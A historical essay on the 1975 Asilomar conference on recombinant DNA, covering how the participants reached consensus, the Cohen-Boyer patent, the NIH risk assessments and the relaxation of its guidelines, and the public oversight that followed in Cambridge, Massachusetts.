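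The lawyers made the letter's general argument that evening. Daniel Singer told the participants that their work raised social as well as scientific questions, and that taxpayers were funding it and would expect a voice. Alexander Capron wanted them to accept that some regulation was necessary, that it might restrict them, and that public bodies would insist on taking part. So the scientists heard that they could not govern the field alone, but they didn't debate the one concrete proposal for sharing the decision before the research resumed.

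Later in 1975, some members of Science for the People criticized the NIH committee and its draft rules for "violating the spirit of the Asilomar meeting", according to the group's *Gene Implantation*. This may have been partly tactical, since quoting scientists' own promises back at them is useful. But the criticism would have made little sense if the group had thought that Asilomar let researchers do whatever they wanted.

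### How the participants reached agreement

If the organizers planned to steer the participants, they did not plan well. Berg admitted on the first morning that they had no experience of reaching this sort of decision. The virus group arrived on Sunday night without realizing that it should already have a draft, and wrote one after dinner. The plasmid group's report was too long for most people to absorb. Brown's group sorted experiments with animal DNA into three classes of hazard and then into subclasses, although its members knew they lacked the information to do so.

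The three reports did not fit together, and somebody had to reconcile them. This gave the organizing committee most of its influence.

Brenner was also influential in person. Rogers called him "the single most forceful presence at Asilomar". On Tuesday, after Watson had called for an end to the moratorium, Brenner asked whether anyone believed that even the work with bacterial DNA carried absolutely no hazard. He added that the participants had not come to settle what would happen "in America next week". He argued for both caution and the weakened bacteria that would let more of the research go ahead, and he probably saw no conflict between the two.

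Wednesday's session with the lawyers is the best evidence that fear of outsiders affected the result. Capron compared the conference to any other technical meeting and called this "counter-phobic behavior", apparently meaning that the scientists were handling their anxiety by plunging into details. Dworkin then described their legal liability. He later wrote that points lawyers would have found elementary struck the scientists as "novel, shocking and frightening". Richard Roblin, one of the organizers, recalled that few of them had known that the secretary of labor was responsible for safety at work. Some were now more willing to accept regulation, provided it came from the NIH rather than a part of the government they didn't know.

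Berg considered that evening the turning point. He told Grace that people who had been inclined to carry on as before now saw that they could not leave without recommending something. Robert Sinsheimer, a Caltech biologist who favored caution, was less pleased because he thought the scientists were responding to the threat of lawsuits rather than to the possibility that somebody might get cancer.

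But the session took place on the last evening, more than two days after Baltimore had announced the exclusions, so it can't be why the agenda was narrow. It helps explain why people with such different opinions agreed so quickly the next morning, and it led them to accept more restriction.

The organizers did not expect the participants to agree. One recalled that the committee had decided against holding a vote "because we thought we would be voted down". They didn't formally need one, since they reported to the Academy and the participants were only advising them. Berg said that the committee would include the participants' views where these were "acceptable and useful to us". This did not satisfy the participants, and someone asked whether they would vote on each paragraph. Then Brenner, an organizer, asked for a show of hands on whether work should proceed. The committee won that vote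 and the later ones easily. One observer never saw more than five or six hands raised against the committee.

It is unclear how well the votes reflected what people thought. Anderson said they had voted yes "in order to meet the deadline and get out", without knowing exactly what the document would contain. Sinsheimer believed the published version differed in several significant ways from the one they had approved. Falkow said the plasmid group was angry because the organizers had overlooked much of its work and put the strictest prohibitions on people who studied microorganisms. He later revised the section on plasmids. Richard Novick wanted the group's full report published as well, but the organizers refused because they worried it might look like a minority report.

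Cohen and Boyer later made more serious claims, which led the author Henry Bourne to suggest that people had been too intimidated to speak or vote honestly. That is hard to reconcile with Rogers's reporting, in which participants interrupt and needle one another, or with Cohen's own behavior, since he protested loudly and voted no. The vote is probably good evidence that most participants wanted to resume work under safeguards, but not that they supported the particular level of containment for each experiment.

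### The patent application

The patent is the most obvious place to look for a selfish motive. Yi reconstructed its history from Stanford's licensing records and other archives, and the dates in that history overlap almost completely with the moratorium.

On May 20, 1974, Victor McElheny of the *New York Times* reported the frog DNA experiment that John Morrow had done with Cohen and Boyer, and suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and approached several scientists, including Berg and Cohen. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave all the profit to industry. (McElheny was later one of the reporters at Asilomar, as he recalled in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*.)

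Cohen submitted a formal description of the invention on June 24, more than three weeks before he and Boyer appeared as signers of the Berg letter. In November, Stanford applied for a patent on behalf of Cohen and of Boyer, who worked at the University of California, San Francisco. The first of the relevant papers had come out a year earlier and the filing deadline was about to pass, which is an ordinary explanation for timing that looks bad.

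Stanford's patent attorney then asked the papers' other authors to sign statements that they were not co-inventors. Morrow and Robert Helling refused. On January 23, 1975, a month before the conference, Morrow wrote to Berg about it. He also asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent methods that the NIH had mostly paid for, and insisted that other scientists be able to do such research "without restraint by your patent". On February 10 Reimers reported to a Stanford administrator on talks with the university's biochemists, who worried about how it would look to seek a patent while telling everyone else to go slow. In Berg's office they had considered abandoning the application or handing it to an outside body, but Stanford went ahead with it.

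At least five people at Asilomar therefore knew about the patent: Cohen, Boyer, Berg, Morrow and Helling. Helling recalled that he asked Cohen about it during the conference and that Cohen "refused to discuss the matter with me in any way".

Yi is not quite consistent about how far the news spread. He writes that widespread awareness did not emerge before or during the conference, but concludes that news of the application "circulated even at Asilomar". His evidence is Helling's question and a passage in which Rogers compares an unnamed man to a "newly busted big-time mobster" hiding behind his hat. Cohen later said that he was the man, but the line does not mention a patent. The safest conclusion seems to be that only a few leading participants knew about the application.

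None of this shows that money narrowed the agenda. Cohen was not an organizer. He belonged to the plasmid group, which wrote the longest and most cautious set of rules, and he voted against the final statement. He told the attorney that he would not gain personally from the patent. Berg, who did help set the agenda, disliked the idea of patenting the work.

Berg's silence is more of a problem. According to Yi, the historian Matthew Cobb has argued that Berg feared publicity about the patent might derail the discussion of safety. Berg may have been right. When someone raised the patent at a symposium at MIT in June 1976, some scientists accused Cohen of trying to control the research. Cohen answered that Stanford would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines, and afterward he told Reimers that he would not object if the university dropped the patent. Still, the participants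 at Asilomar did not know that two of their colleagues might soon hold the rights to the method they were making rules for. A modern committee would expect those two colleagues to disclose that.

It also weakens the claim that the applications were too speculative to discuss. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes researchers as excited by the possibility of making drugs such as insulin, and Stanford thought the prospect real enough to pay a lawyer. Morrow's objection was also about research freedom. If the organizers had mainly wanted to protect scientists' freedom to work, it is odd that they left out a patent on the basic method.

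### Prudence or self-protection

Berg replies to the critics that a conference of this kind can reach agreement only on risks that experts know how to address. He told Grace that several later meetings on embryonic stem cells had failed because the argument was about when life begins, and people talked past one another. His answer is good, though limited. Four days at Asilomar would not have settled the ethics of altering human beings, and trying to settle them might well have left the dangerous experiments without rules.

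But agreement also kept the decision in scientists' hands. Historians differ on how Baltimore put this to the participants. Fredrickson, who used the tapes, has him saying that if they failed to reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to, which sounds like a reminder of their responsibility. Krimsky has him saying that the issue would in that case be taken out of their hands, which sounds like a warning. Both versions are paraphrases, and Baltimore could easily have meant both the reminder and the warning.

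One way to tell the two motives apart is to look at how strict the rules were. People who mainly wanted to be left alone would have written lenient rules, or at least spared their own experiments. Many individuals did try to spare their own. Berg was struck by how readily scientists saw risks in everyone's work but theirs, and Pollack admitted that it was easy for him to worry about recombinant DNA because his research did not depend on it. But the committee restricted experiments with animal viruses, even though two of its members, Berg and Baltimore, worked with them. Its statement put these experiments in the moderate-risk class and required them to wait for safer host organisms.

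The scientists at Asilomar also cared a great deal about who would regulate them, which suggests that safety was not their only concern. They preferred the NIH, which funded them and took their advice, to the Department of Labor, and Cohen later campaigned against legislation. They had respectable reasons, since the NIH understood the research and could revise its rules more easily than Congress could revise a law. Yet even Fredrickson, who ran the NIH, writes that scientists' belief in their autonomy and their right to regulate themselves became the "central dramatic theme" of the controversy. On this evidence, the organizers were willing to give up a good deal of freedom to do experiments but much less willing to let other people write the restrictions.

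Neither case settles why the organizers dropped the wider subjects, which they did before anyone had written a rule. The most direct evidence would be what they said to one another when they planned the program. Roblin and Herman Lewis of the National Science Foundation both took notes at the meeting of September 10, 1974, and their notes are in the MIT collection. Notes about time and expertise would support Berg, and notes about keeping Congress away would support Krimsky.

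The organizers could have asked others to take up the questions they put aside, but the Berg letter asked the NIH only for a committee on hazards. In 1974, after the letter appeared, the French government set up one committee of experts to work out safety rules and another to consider the ethical problems. The second committee included the molecular biologists Jacques Monod and François Jacob. This arrangement kept ethics out of the safety discussion without abandoning the ethical questions or taking them away from scientists.

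## Was the risk judged correctly, and who judged it?

The scientists who drew up the 1976 NIH guidelines had almost no data on the harm they were trying to prevent. By the end of 1980, most recombinant DNA experiments needed only the precautions of an ordinary microbiology laboratory. Insiders describe the change as a correction made after biologists learned more and found the danger much smaller than they had feared. Wright agreed that biologists had changed their minds, but she thought they had done so after examining only part of the danger.

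*Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), the Office of Technology Assessment's report to Congress, broke the feared accident into steps. A hazardous gene has to get into a microbe. The microbe has to escape, multiply and establish itself outside the laboratory, and then make enough of something harmful to cause disease. The chance of the accident is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, so if any one step is very unlikely, the whole accident is too.

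Many of the tests the NIH paid for examined how well *E. coli* survived. The Naval Biosciences Laboratory staged spills of the bacteria. Researchers at the University of Michigan followed them in mice, a group at Tufts tested them in mice and human volunteers, and a group at the University of Texas looked for survivors in sewage treatment plants. Spending on these contracts peaked in 1978 at a little over half a million dollars.

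### Bethesda and Falmouth

On August 31, 1976, two months after the guidelines came out, the NIH gathered a small group, mostly virologists and infectious disease specialists, in Bethesda, Maryland, to discuss which experiments would best test the risks. According to Wright's 1986 study, *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?*, they thought it very unlikely that anyone could turn K-12, the usual laboratory strain, into a germ that could cause an epidemic, but they did not rule out illness among laboratory workers. They also talked about what would reassure the public, and Wright took her title from a participant's remark that this was "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

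A larger workshop met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, on June 20–21, 1977. It brought together 45 experts in infectious disease and microbiology, the kind of people Ephraim Anderson had missed at Asilomar, although the Wellcome Collection's catalogue entry for the proceedings, *Risk Assessment of Recombinant DNA Experimentation with E. coli K12*, notes that Sydney Brenner was there too. Their main question was whether foreign DNA could make K-12 dangerous. The Office of Technology Assessment lists three conclusions:

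- K-12 does not flourish in the human gut.
- Nobody had shown that the plasmids allowed under the guidelines spread from K-12 to other *E. coli* in the gut.
- K-12 does not become a harmful strain even when researchers use standard genetic techniques to give it genes known to help other bacteria cause disease.

The last of these is the most impressive. If scientists could not make K-12 harmful on purpose, a random piece of frog DNA was unlikely to do it by accident. The conclusion about plasmids is weaker, because failing to observe transfer doesn't prove it cannot happen. It also matters more than it may seem, because resident strains of *E. coli* do flourish in the gut.

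Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts, who chaired the workshop, wrote to Fredrickson that the participants had agreed unanimously that K-12 could not become an "epidemic pathogen". Some scientists objected that the participants had reached no such agreement about the transfer of plasmids to wild strains. Gorbach's letter circulated while Congress was considering legislation. The proceedings did not come out until May 1978, so for most of a year outsiders had a summary but not the papers it was based on.

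The summary also became broader as people repeated it. Six years later, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a history by the NIH official Talbot, described a consensus that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Talbot left out the word "epidemic", so a clone that made one technician ill would contradict his version but not Gorbach's.

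Roy Curtiss, the best-known convert, changed his mind shortly before Falmouth. In 1974 he had wanted tighter restrictions than the Berg letter's, but in April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that he had reassessed the risks. McGarity and Bayer (1983), in *Federal Regulation of Emerging Genetic Technologies*, call this perhaps the most dramatic reversal of the period and attribute it to Curtiss's own research. He came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and urged the NIH to ease their containment. Curtiss did such experiments himself, so easier rules would help him, but they would have helped him in 1974 as well.

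### Ascot

Scientists from the NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) met at Ascot, England, on January 26–28, 1978, to discuss the most worrying class of experiment, cloning the DNA of viruses. John Tooze, an organizer on the European side, described the meeting in a history published by EMBO, though he gives the meeting's date as March 31, presumably a slip. In December 1977 he had gone to Washington and told the NIH that its rules on viruses were nonsense. To his surprise, the Americans suggested a workshop in Britain.

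The participants concluded that a virus's DNA was probably less dangerous inside E. coli K-12 than in the virus itself. A virus particle has evolved to enter cells using its protein coat, which its genes lack when they are on a plasmid in a feeble bacterium. Yet the 1976 guidelines let scientists handle live SV40 virus under less strict conditions than bacteria carrying its genes.

This is a good argument, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate the absolute risk of either procedure. Its gap, as some critics pointed out, is that a gut bacterium might carry viral genes to parts of the body that the virus would not normally reach. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions this objection but adds that there was no evidence that viruses could readily escape from the bacteria and cause infection.

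If it was safer to study viral genomes in *E. coli*, Tooze then asked, could it really be dangerous to study all the other genomes? This wider conclusion doesn't quite follow. The comparison worked for viruses because the starting material was already infectious. A toxin gene that is harmless in a plant nobody eats may be dangerous when it is moved into a bacterium that lives in people.

Tooze is also frank about motives. He says that many members of the European committee wanted to do recombinant DNA experiments, and that the Americans came to Ascot "anxious to use this as a way of dismantling where they'd got themselves". His account strongly supports Wright's, but the argument about viruses holds up regardless of what the people who made it hoped to gain.

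### The polyoma experiments

Scientists at the NIH tested a version of Pollack's fear about *E. coli* carrying tumor virus genes, in mice and hamsters instead of people. They chose polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40, to make the test as sensitive as possible. A few molecules of its DNA could cause tumors when injected, and it was the most infective tumor virus known for hamsters.

Israel, Chan, Rowe and Martin inserted the complete polyoma virus genome into a plasmid and grew it in a weakened strain of *E. coli* K-12. In a maximum-containment laboratory at Frederick, Maryland, they gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection and checked them for polyoma infection. A companion study used a phage as the vector, and another looked for tumors in hamsters. The results appeared in *Science* in 1979. The bacteria carrying the plasmid gave none of the animals polyoma and caused no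 tumors.

Some combinations of plasmid and viral DNA did cause infections when the researchers tested the DNA without the bacteria, so critics could fairly say that cloned viral DNA was not harmless in every form. But this result also makes the main finding more convincing, because it shows that the bacteria had failed to deliver DNA that could still start an infection, not DNA that cloning had broken.

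In Britain, Ken Murray did a similar experiment at Porton Down, a government research center with high-containment laboratories, for the European committee. Earlier, Szeto, Hamer and colleagues (1977) had found in *Cloning of cauliflower mosaic virus (CLMV) DNA in Escherichia coli* that a plasmid carrying the virus's DNA did not infect test plants.

Most specialists, but not all, accepted that the polyoma result applied to tumor viruses in general. Polyoma might have some peculiarity that made it harmless in bacteria, and at one RAC meeting someone suggested testing several more viruses. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the number needed depended on how a person perceived the risk. One careful worst-case test was enough for some people, while others would not be satisfied however many viruses were tested.

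Newspapers had suggested that *E. coli* with the human insulin gene might colonize people and upset their hormones, so participants at a workshop in Pasadena in April 1980 estimated the worst case. They assumed that engineered bacteria replaced all the *E. coli* in someone's gut, devoted 30 percent of their protein production to the precursor of insulin, and passed all of it into the blood. On those assumptions, the bacteria would add 0.6 units a day, about 2 percent of the 25 to 30 units the body already makes. For several other hormones the change was under 10 percent.

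The same sort of calculation was less reassuring for interferon, a protein doctors were trying as a cancer treatment. Bacteria might release about 70 micrograms, the largest daily dose then in use, and nobody knew the effect of long exposure. So the estimated risk varied from gene to gene, even with the same bacterium.

### How the NIH relaxed the guidelines

Talbot and the Office of Technology Assessment between them give the steps:

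- **June 1976.** Local biosafety committees and an NIH office had to review every permitted experiment, in principle before it began.
- **September 1977.** After Falmouth, the NIH published the RAC's proposed revisions. Witnesses discussed them at a public meeting in December.
- **July 1978.** The NIH published a new proposal that took up 136 pages of the *Federal Register* and mailed it to more than 2,500 people. It received 170 responses and held a hearing in September.
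- **December 22, 1978.** The revised guidelines lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those thought least hazardous. The NIH office no longer reviewed most experiments in advance. The guidelines also gained a procedure for changing them, which the NIH then used about every three months.
- **January 1980.** A new section let private companies register their experiments voluntarily.
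- **November 1980.** Federal registration ended for any experiment whose containment level the guidelines specified, about 97 percent of those permitted. By then scientists could do about 85 percent at the lowest levels of containment.
- **1981–1982.** The RAC considered ending nearly all the requirements for most research. As McGarity and Bayer report, many of the public comments favored keeping mandatory federal controls, and the NIH settled for relaxing them further. The revision of August 1982 exempted many more experiments.

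The order of events fits poorly with the claim that the rules simply followed the research. The RAC's charter had called for a program of risk assessment since October 1974, but the NIH didn't publish a formal plan until 1979, after the first major relaxation of the rules. The polyoma papers also came out after that relaxation, though NIH officials may well have known the results already. In December 1978 the agency relied heavily on the judgment of experts at Falmouth and Ascot, along with the survival tests.

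The people advising the NIH were mostly scientists as well. The RAC began as a committee of 14 scientists and added a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. It wasn't until the 1978 revision that it grew to 25 members, at least six of them from fields such as law, public policy or environmental health. The enlarged committee kept loosening the rules, so a shortage of outsiders can't be the whole explanation. But its charter still described it as "a technical committee, established to look at a specific problem".

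The committee's technical knowledge was sometimes what the public needed. One application failed to mention that the species supplying the DNA made a potent neurotoxin. A member who happened to know the species pointed this out, and the committee rejected the application. The episode also shows that some experiments remained plainly hazardous, whatever the experts had concluded about K-12.

### Wright's argument about the consensus

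Wright's 1986 study compares what the experts discussed at the three meetings with what scientists later said the meetings had proved. In 1974 and 1975 biologists had worried about many organisms and many kinds of harm, including to laboratory workers and the environment. At Bethesda and Falmouth the discussion narrowed to whether a weakened laboratory strain could start an epidemic. The answer was reassuring, and scientists and officials then cited it, in Congress and elsewhere, as evidence that recombinant DNA research in general was safe. Wright attributed the choice of question to the politics of the time, since the public feared an epidemic and the scientists feared legislation.

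The Office of Technology Assessment's list of steps makes her point clearer. Most of the evidence about K-12 concerned how poorly it multiplies and establishes itself outside the laboratory. An epidemic cannot happen without that step, but a technician who swallows a large dose of toxin-producing bacteria might become ill even if the bacteria all die within a day.

The office, which did not object to the research, accepted part of this criticism. It found that all the risk experiments so far had dealt with a single genus of bacterium, and said that other organisms, such as yeast and *Bacillus subtilis*, might need their own assessments. In a 1981 plan quoted by McGarity and Bayer, the NIH itself wrote that "there still remain selected areas where data are insufficient to determine risk".

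Scientists could answer that it made sense to start with K-12, because about 80 percent of the experiments covered by the guidelines used it, and with epidemics, because an epidemic was the worst outcome and the only one that threatened people unconnected to the research. They could add that if K-12 could not establish itself outside the laboratory, it could not start an epidemic whatever gene it carried, so researchers did not have to test thousands of genes one by one.

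They also had evidence unrelated to K-12's frailty. In 1977 biologists discovered that the genes of animals and plants contain interruptions, which a cell has to edit out before it can use the gene. Bacteria generally can't do this editing, so a random piece of animal DNA in a bacterium was unlikely to produce a working protein, and "shotgun" experiments began to look much less alarming. The discovery came out of research that used recombinant DNA, which lends some support to Kourilsky's complaint that nobody could learn the real risk without doing experiments.

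Later experience supports the scientists on K-12, since decades of work have turned up nothing to suggest that ordinary genes enable it to cause epidemics. Berg and Singer add that the fear of breaching barriers between species faded as biologists found that DNA moves between species in nature. Wright seems right, however, that people extended the consensus beyond the evidence available in 1978. The broader claim has since held for most experiments, but not all. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding a single mouse gene, for an immune signal called interleukin-4, to mousepox virus made it lethal to mice that normally resist the disease. Unlike K-12, the virus they started with already caused disease.

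### What a clean record can prove

Berg and Singer cite "literally millions of experiments" without incident. How much this record proves depends on how similar the experiments were, as the standard calculation below shows with hypothetical numbers.

If every experiment of a certain kind has the same unknown chance, p, of causing an accident, and one experiment does not affect another, the chance that n experiments all pass without an accident is (1 − p)^n. The highest accident rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on p is about 3/n.

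| Comparable experiments without an accident | Upper bound on the accident rate |
|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 0 | none |

A safety record limits the likely accident rate only for comparable experiments. Three million experiments with harmless genes in E. coli K-12 put a very low upper limit on the accident rate for such experiments, but no limit on the rate for a toxin gene in a different bacterium. If researchers have done the toxin experiment 30 times without an accident, that record alone is compatible with an accident rate of one in ten. Any further reassurance has to come from knowing how the gene and the organism work.

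The experiments that most worried the Asilomar participants are the ones the record covers least, because the rules restricted or prohibited them. In 1981 the guidelines still prohibited cloning DNA from certain dangerous germs, cloning genes for toxins that affect vertebrates, and deliberately releasing engineered organisms, unless the NIH granted an exception.

The calculation also shows that the record could prove little when scientists first changed their minds. If each of the 250 studies in Berg's unpublished statement of early 1978 counts as one trial, the upper bound is 1.2 percent, an intolerable rate for epidemics. That bound is too high, since one study could include many experiments. But scientists who felt safe in 1978 must have been relying mainly on what they knew about K-12, because the record became strong enough to support their view only later.

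The judgment also depends on what counts as an incident. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that there was no documented hazard to public health. Fredrickson's memoir continues to 1999, when Jesse Gelsinger, a relatively healthy volunteer, died in a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors had given him an engineered virus deliberately, so his death did not involve the kind of escape that people feared in 1975, but it would count in a record of everyone harmed by recombinant DNA.

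### Three explanations of the record

The hazard may never have been large, containment may have worked, or harm may have gone unnoticed. These explanations are compatible, and each could be true of a different kind of experiment.

For ordinary work with K-12, the first explanation is the best supported. It accounts for the polyoma result, the failed attempts to make K-12 virulent, and what happened after the rules changed and most experiments moved into ordinary laboratories. If high-grade laboratories had been containing a serious danger, the move should have led to accidents, but Talbot wrote in 1983 that nobody had yet demonstrated any actual hazard.

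Containment is harder to assess because K-12 is a form of biological containment. Biologists had chosen a host that survives poorly outside the laboratory, and they kept using it after they stopped using air locks. Relaxing the rules therefore tested whether elaborate laboratories were necessary, but not what would have happened if everyone had used a vigorous wild strain. The rules stayed strict for dangerous germs and toxin genes, and containment may deserve much of the credit there.

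The more firmly someone believes that the original fears were mistaken, the less protection they can attribute to the rules, because if most of the experiments were harmless to begin with, laboratories with no rules would have had nearly the same safety record. This complicates the argument that the record is an achievement of self-regulation. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016), for example, credits scientists' openness and engagement with four decades of successful self-regulation.

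Unnoticed harm is the explanation hardest to rule out from the record. The guidelines left each institution to decide whether its workers needed medical surveillance, so nobody collected comprehensive figures. Companies that did monitor their workers had different rules. Eli Lilly sent employees to a doctor if they were ill for more than five days, while at Abbott Laboratories a physician looked into any absence of more than one day among those working with recombinant DNA. If people notice only one accident in ten, the upper bound in the calculation rises from 3/n to 30/n.

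Hospitals would almost certainly have noticed an epidemic, whether or not anyone was monitoring laboratories. But a few mild infections, or a slight increase in cancer decades later, could easily have gone unnoticed. Nobody would have noticed the SV40 infections in Berg's own laboratory without blood tests.

Laboratories can also miss contamination in their own materials. Stang, Petrasch-Parwez and colleagues (2009), in *Unintended spread of a biosafety level 2 recombinant retrovirus*, first suspected contamination in one of their cell lines when they saw virus-like particles under an electron microscope. Standard genetic tests for such viruses are very sensitive, but they work only if someone already knows which virus to look for.

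## Did Asilomar open the debate to the public or keep it out?

In January 1977 a board of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked the federal government to keep a national register of people who worked with recombinant DNA, which would have made it harder to miss slow or mild illnesses among them. Nobody at Asilomar had planned for boards like this, but the conference's admirers often credit it with starting public discussion of science policy. Baskin and colleagues go further and say that the people behind the first NIH guidelines were open to other disciplines, the media and the public to a degree unprecedented then and unmatched since.

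The critics answer that the public got a voice only by contesting what scientists had already settled. In Issues in Science and Technology, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha accuse science of using self-regulation to "shape the forms of governance that societies are allowed to consider". Berg's own recollections partly support the critics. *Trust in Science*, an essay on gene editing, quotes him as writing in 2008 that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They may still have started such a debate, though probably unintentionally.

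### A building permit in Cambridge

The first large public argument took place at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor in early 1976. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in Science for the People's magazine, reports that Susan Wright and other faculty members objected to a planned laboratory, and that more than 600 people attended a two-day forum. Two faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously.

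Cambridge residents got involved because Harvard needed the city's permission to build. Scheffler found the university's first notice in the classified advertisements of a local paper on February 19, 1976. It announced a meeting about renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but did not mention recombinant DNA, and hardly anyone came. Harvard's own biologists disagreed about the project, a planned P3 laboratory, and some who were worried invited a city councilor, Barbara Ackermann, to a meeting of the university's research policy committee. On June 8 the *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci.

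Vellucci had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. He also had a more serious reason to listen, because his supporters lived among the factories of East Cambridge and he suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work.

The council held hearings on June 23 and July 7. The NIH issued its guidelines on the day of the first hearing, and Maxine Singer brought them to it. She had been among the more cautious people at Asilomar, and in the recordings used in Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), she sounds surprised to be grouped with those who were not concerned. Vellucci told the speakers to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, and demanded a guarantee of zero risk, which no scientist could honestly give. When Mark Ptashne of Harvard said that no recombinant DNA experiment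 had ever produced a known dangerous organism, a councilor named David Clem asked what Ptashne would do if he produced one.

Clem decided he could not evaluate the scientific risk, so he looked at how the guidelines had come about. He asked Singer whether she believed in civilian control of the military, to make the point that people with an interest in an activity should not also regulate it. Jonathan King, a molecular biologist at MIT, compared the guidelines to safety rules for tobacco written by the tobacco industry. The participants at Asilomar could ignore this objection, but the council had to respond, because Massachusetts law let a city ban activities that might harm public health.

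Vellucci proposed a two-year ban on all recombinant DNA experiments. Ptashne protested that this would stop nearly everything his department did, including work that nobody considered dangerous. The council instead voted 5 to 4 for a three-month pause. Scheffler describes the pause as covering all recombinant DNA work, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), written that summer, says it covered only P3 and P4 experiments and complains that the rest continued. The group also complained that Harvard's representatives had drawn up the list of speakers for both sides.

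### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

The council also asked for a board to study the hazards. In a letter of August 6, 1976 (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen its members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed opinions. So he picked residents from different parts of the city.

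The board had nine members. The health commissioner, Francis Comunale, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, became chairman. The others included a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse, a former councilor and Sheldon Krimsky. Cambridge Day says that none of them had any experience in biology research, which is probably true, though one member, John Brusch, was a physician certified in infectious disease.

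Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. The board could hire consultants with his approval and ask the universities for laboratory plans and committee reports. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. The members treated the inquiry as a trial and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". That standard was high, but evidence could meet it, unlike Vellucci's demand for a guarantee.

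In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. With the law that followed, its main proposals were these:

- Nobody in Cambridge could do experiments that needed more than a P3 laboratory and an EK2 host, so P4 work was out.
- Institutions had to monitor workers' health and check whether engineered organisms survived or escaped.
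- The biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT had to include a representative of the technicians, and workers had to have safety training.
- A five-member Cambridge Biohazards Committee would oversee all the recombinant DNA research in the city.
- The federal government should extend the guidelines to industry, keep the register of workers and pay for health monitoring.

Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that Vellucci wanted to extend the pause by another 90 days, but the council approved 30. In February the council unanimously enacted almost all of the board's recommendations.

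### How well the board judged the risk

Krimsky thought the board had proved that ordinary citizens could understand a complex technical dispute and reach a "sensible and thoughtful" decision, but he was a member, so his assessment is hardly independent. Park and Thacher are more persuasive because they wanted a much tougher result and still concluded that non-experts could judge experts.

The decision itself is harder to interpret, because the board ended up close to the NIH guidelines. It may have worked through the evidence and agreed with the experts, or it may have deferred to them. The best evidence that it thought for itself is that it went further than the guidelines in some places. Krimsky writes that members noticed how many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogy, evolutionary theory and a narrow set of data. They were right, since the Falmouth workshop was still five months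 away and the polyoma results did not appear until 1979. The members also worried about illnesses that might take years to develop, so they wanted a register.

The members asked who would notice if the experts had misjudged the chance that *E. coli* K-12 would colonize someone's gut, and whom the rules left out. They didn't need to estimate that chance themselves. Laypeople can ask such questions as well as biologists can, and perhaps more readily, since they have no experiments waiting. The ban on P4 work, by contrast, expressed how much risk the residents of a crowded city were willing to accept, which no expert could have determined for them.

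The board had unusual advantages. It had four months, the power to summon witnesses, and local scientists who disagreed openly enough for its members to hear both sides argued well. Park and Thacher doubted that another city could count on choosing such a good board. At the hearings, the same scientists had spoken to equally intelligent laypeople over two long evenings, and the result was mostly shouting. Councilor Saundra Graham asked "why this has been dropped in our laps". Cambridge is therefore good evidence of what a small group can do with time and authority, but little evidence of public opinion on technical risk in general.

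The law also hindered research. David Baltimore wrote to MIT's provost that the city had forbidden experiments the NIH allowed, and added, "We need to be cloning now." Some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere. The city's new health commissioner was unmoved and said that if suitably safe organisms did not exist, that was "a motivation to create them".

Local knowledge became more useful when companies arrived. In 1980 the biotechnology firm Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in East Cambridge, and the city reconvened the board. The board learned that many nearby buildings used wooden sewer pipes that were more than a century old and known to leak into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste before it reached the sewer. But the application also revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its recombinant DNA law in 1978. Its biohazards committee had nearly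 collapsed for lack of members, because volunteers found it hard to keep monitoring a danger that people no longer feared.

### Who let the public in

The insiders are right that Asilomar helped to make all this possible. The Berg letter and the conference had put recombinant DNA in the newspapers, and the grading of laboratories that grew out of the conference gave residents something definite to object to. Plasmids would have meant little to Vellucci, but a P3 laboratory was one step below the most dangerous kind, and he could ask why it should be in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. People also remembered the scientists' earlier alarm. In 1981 an alderman in neighboring Somerville asked a company's scientists how they thought residents felt about something that had frightened scientists five years before.

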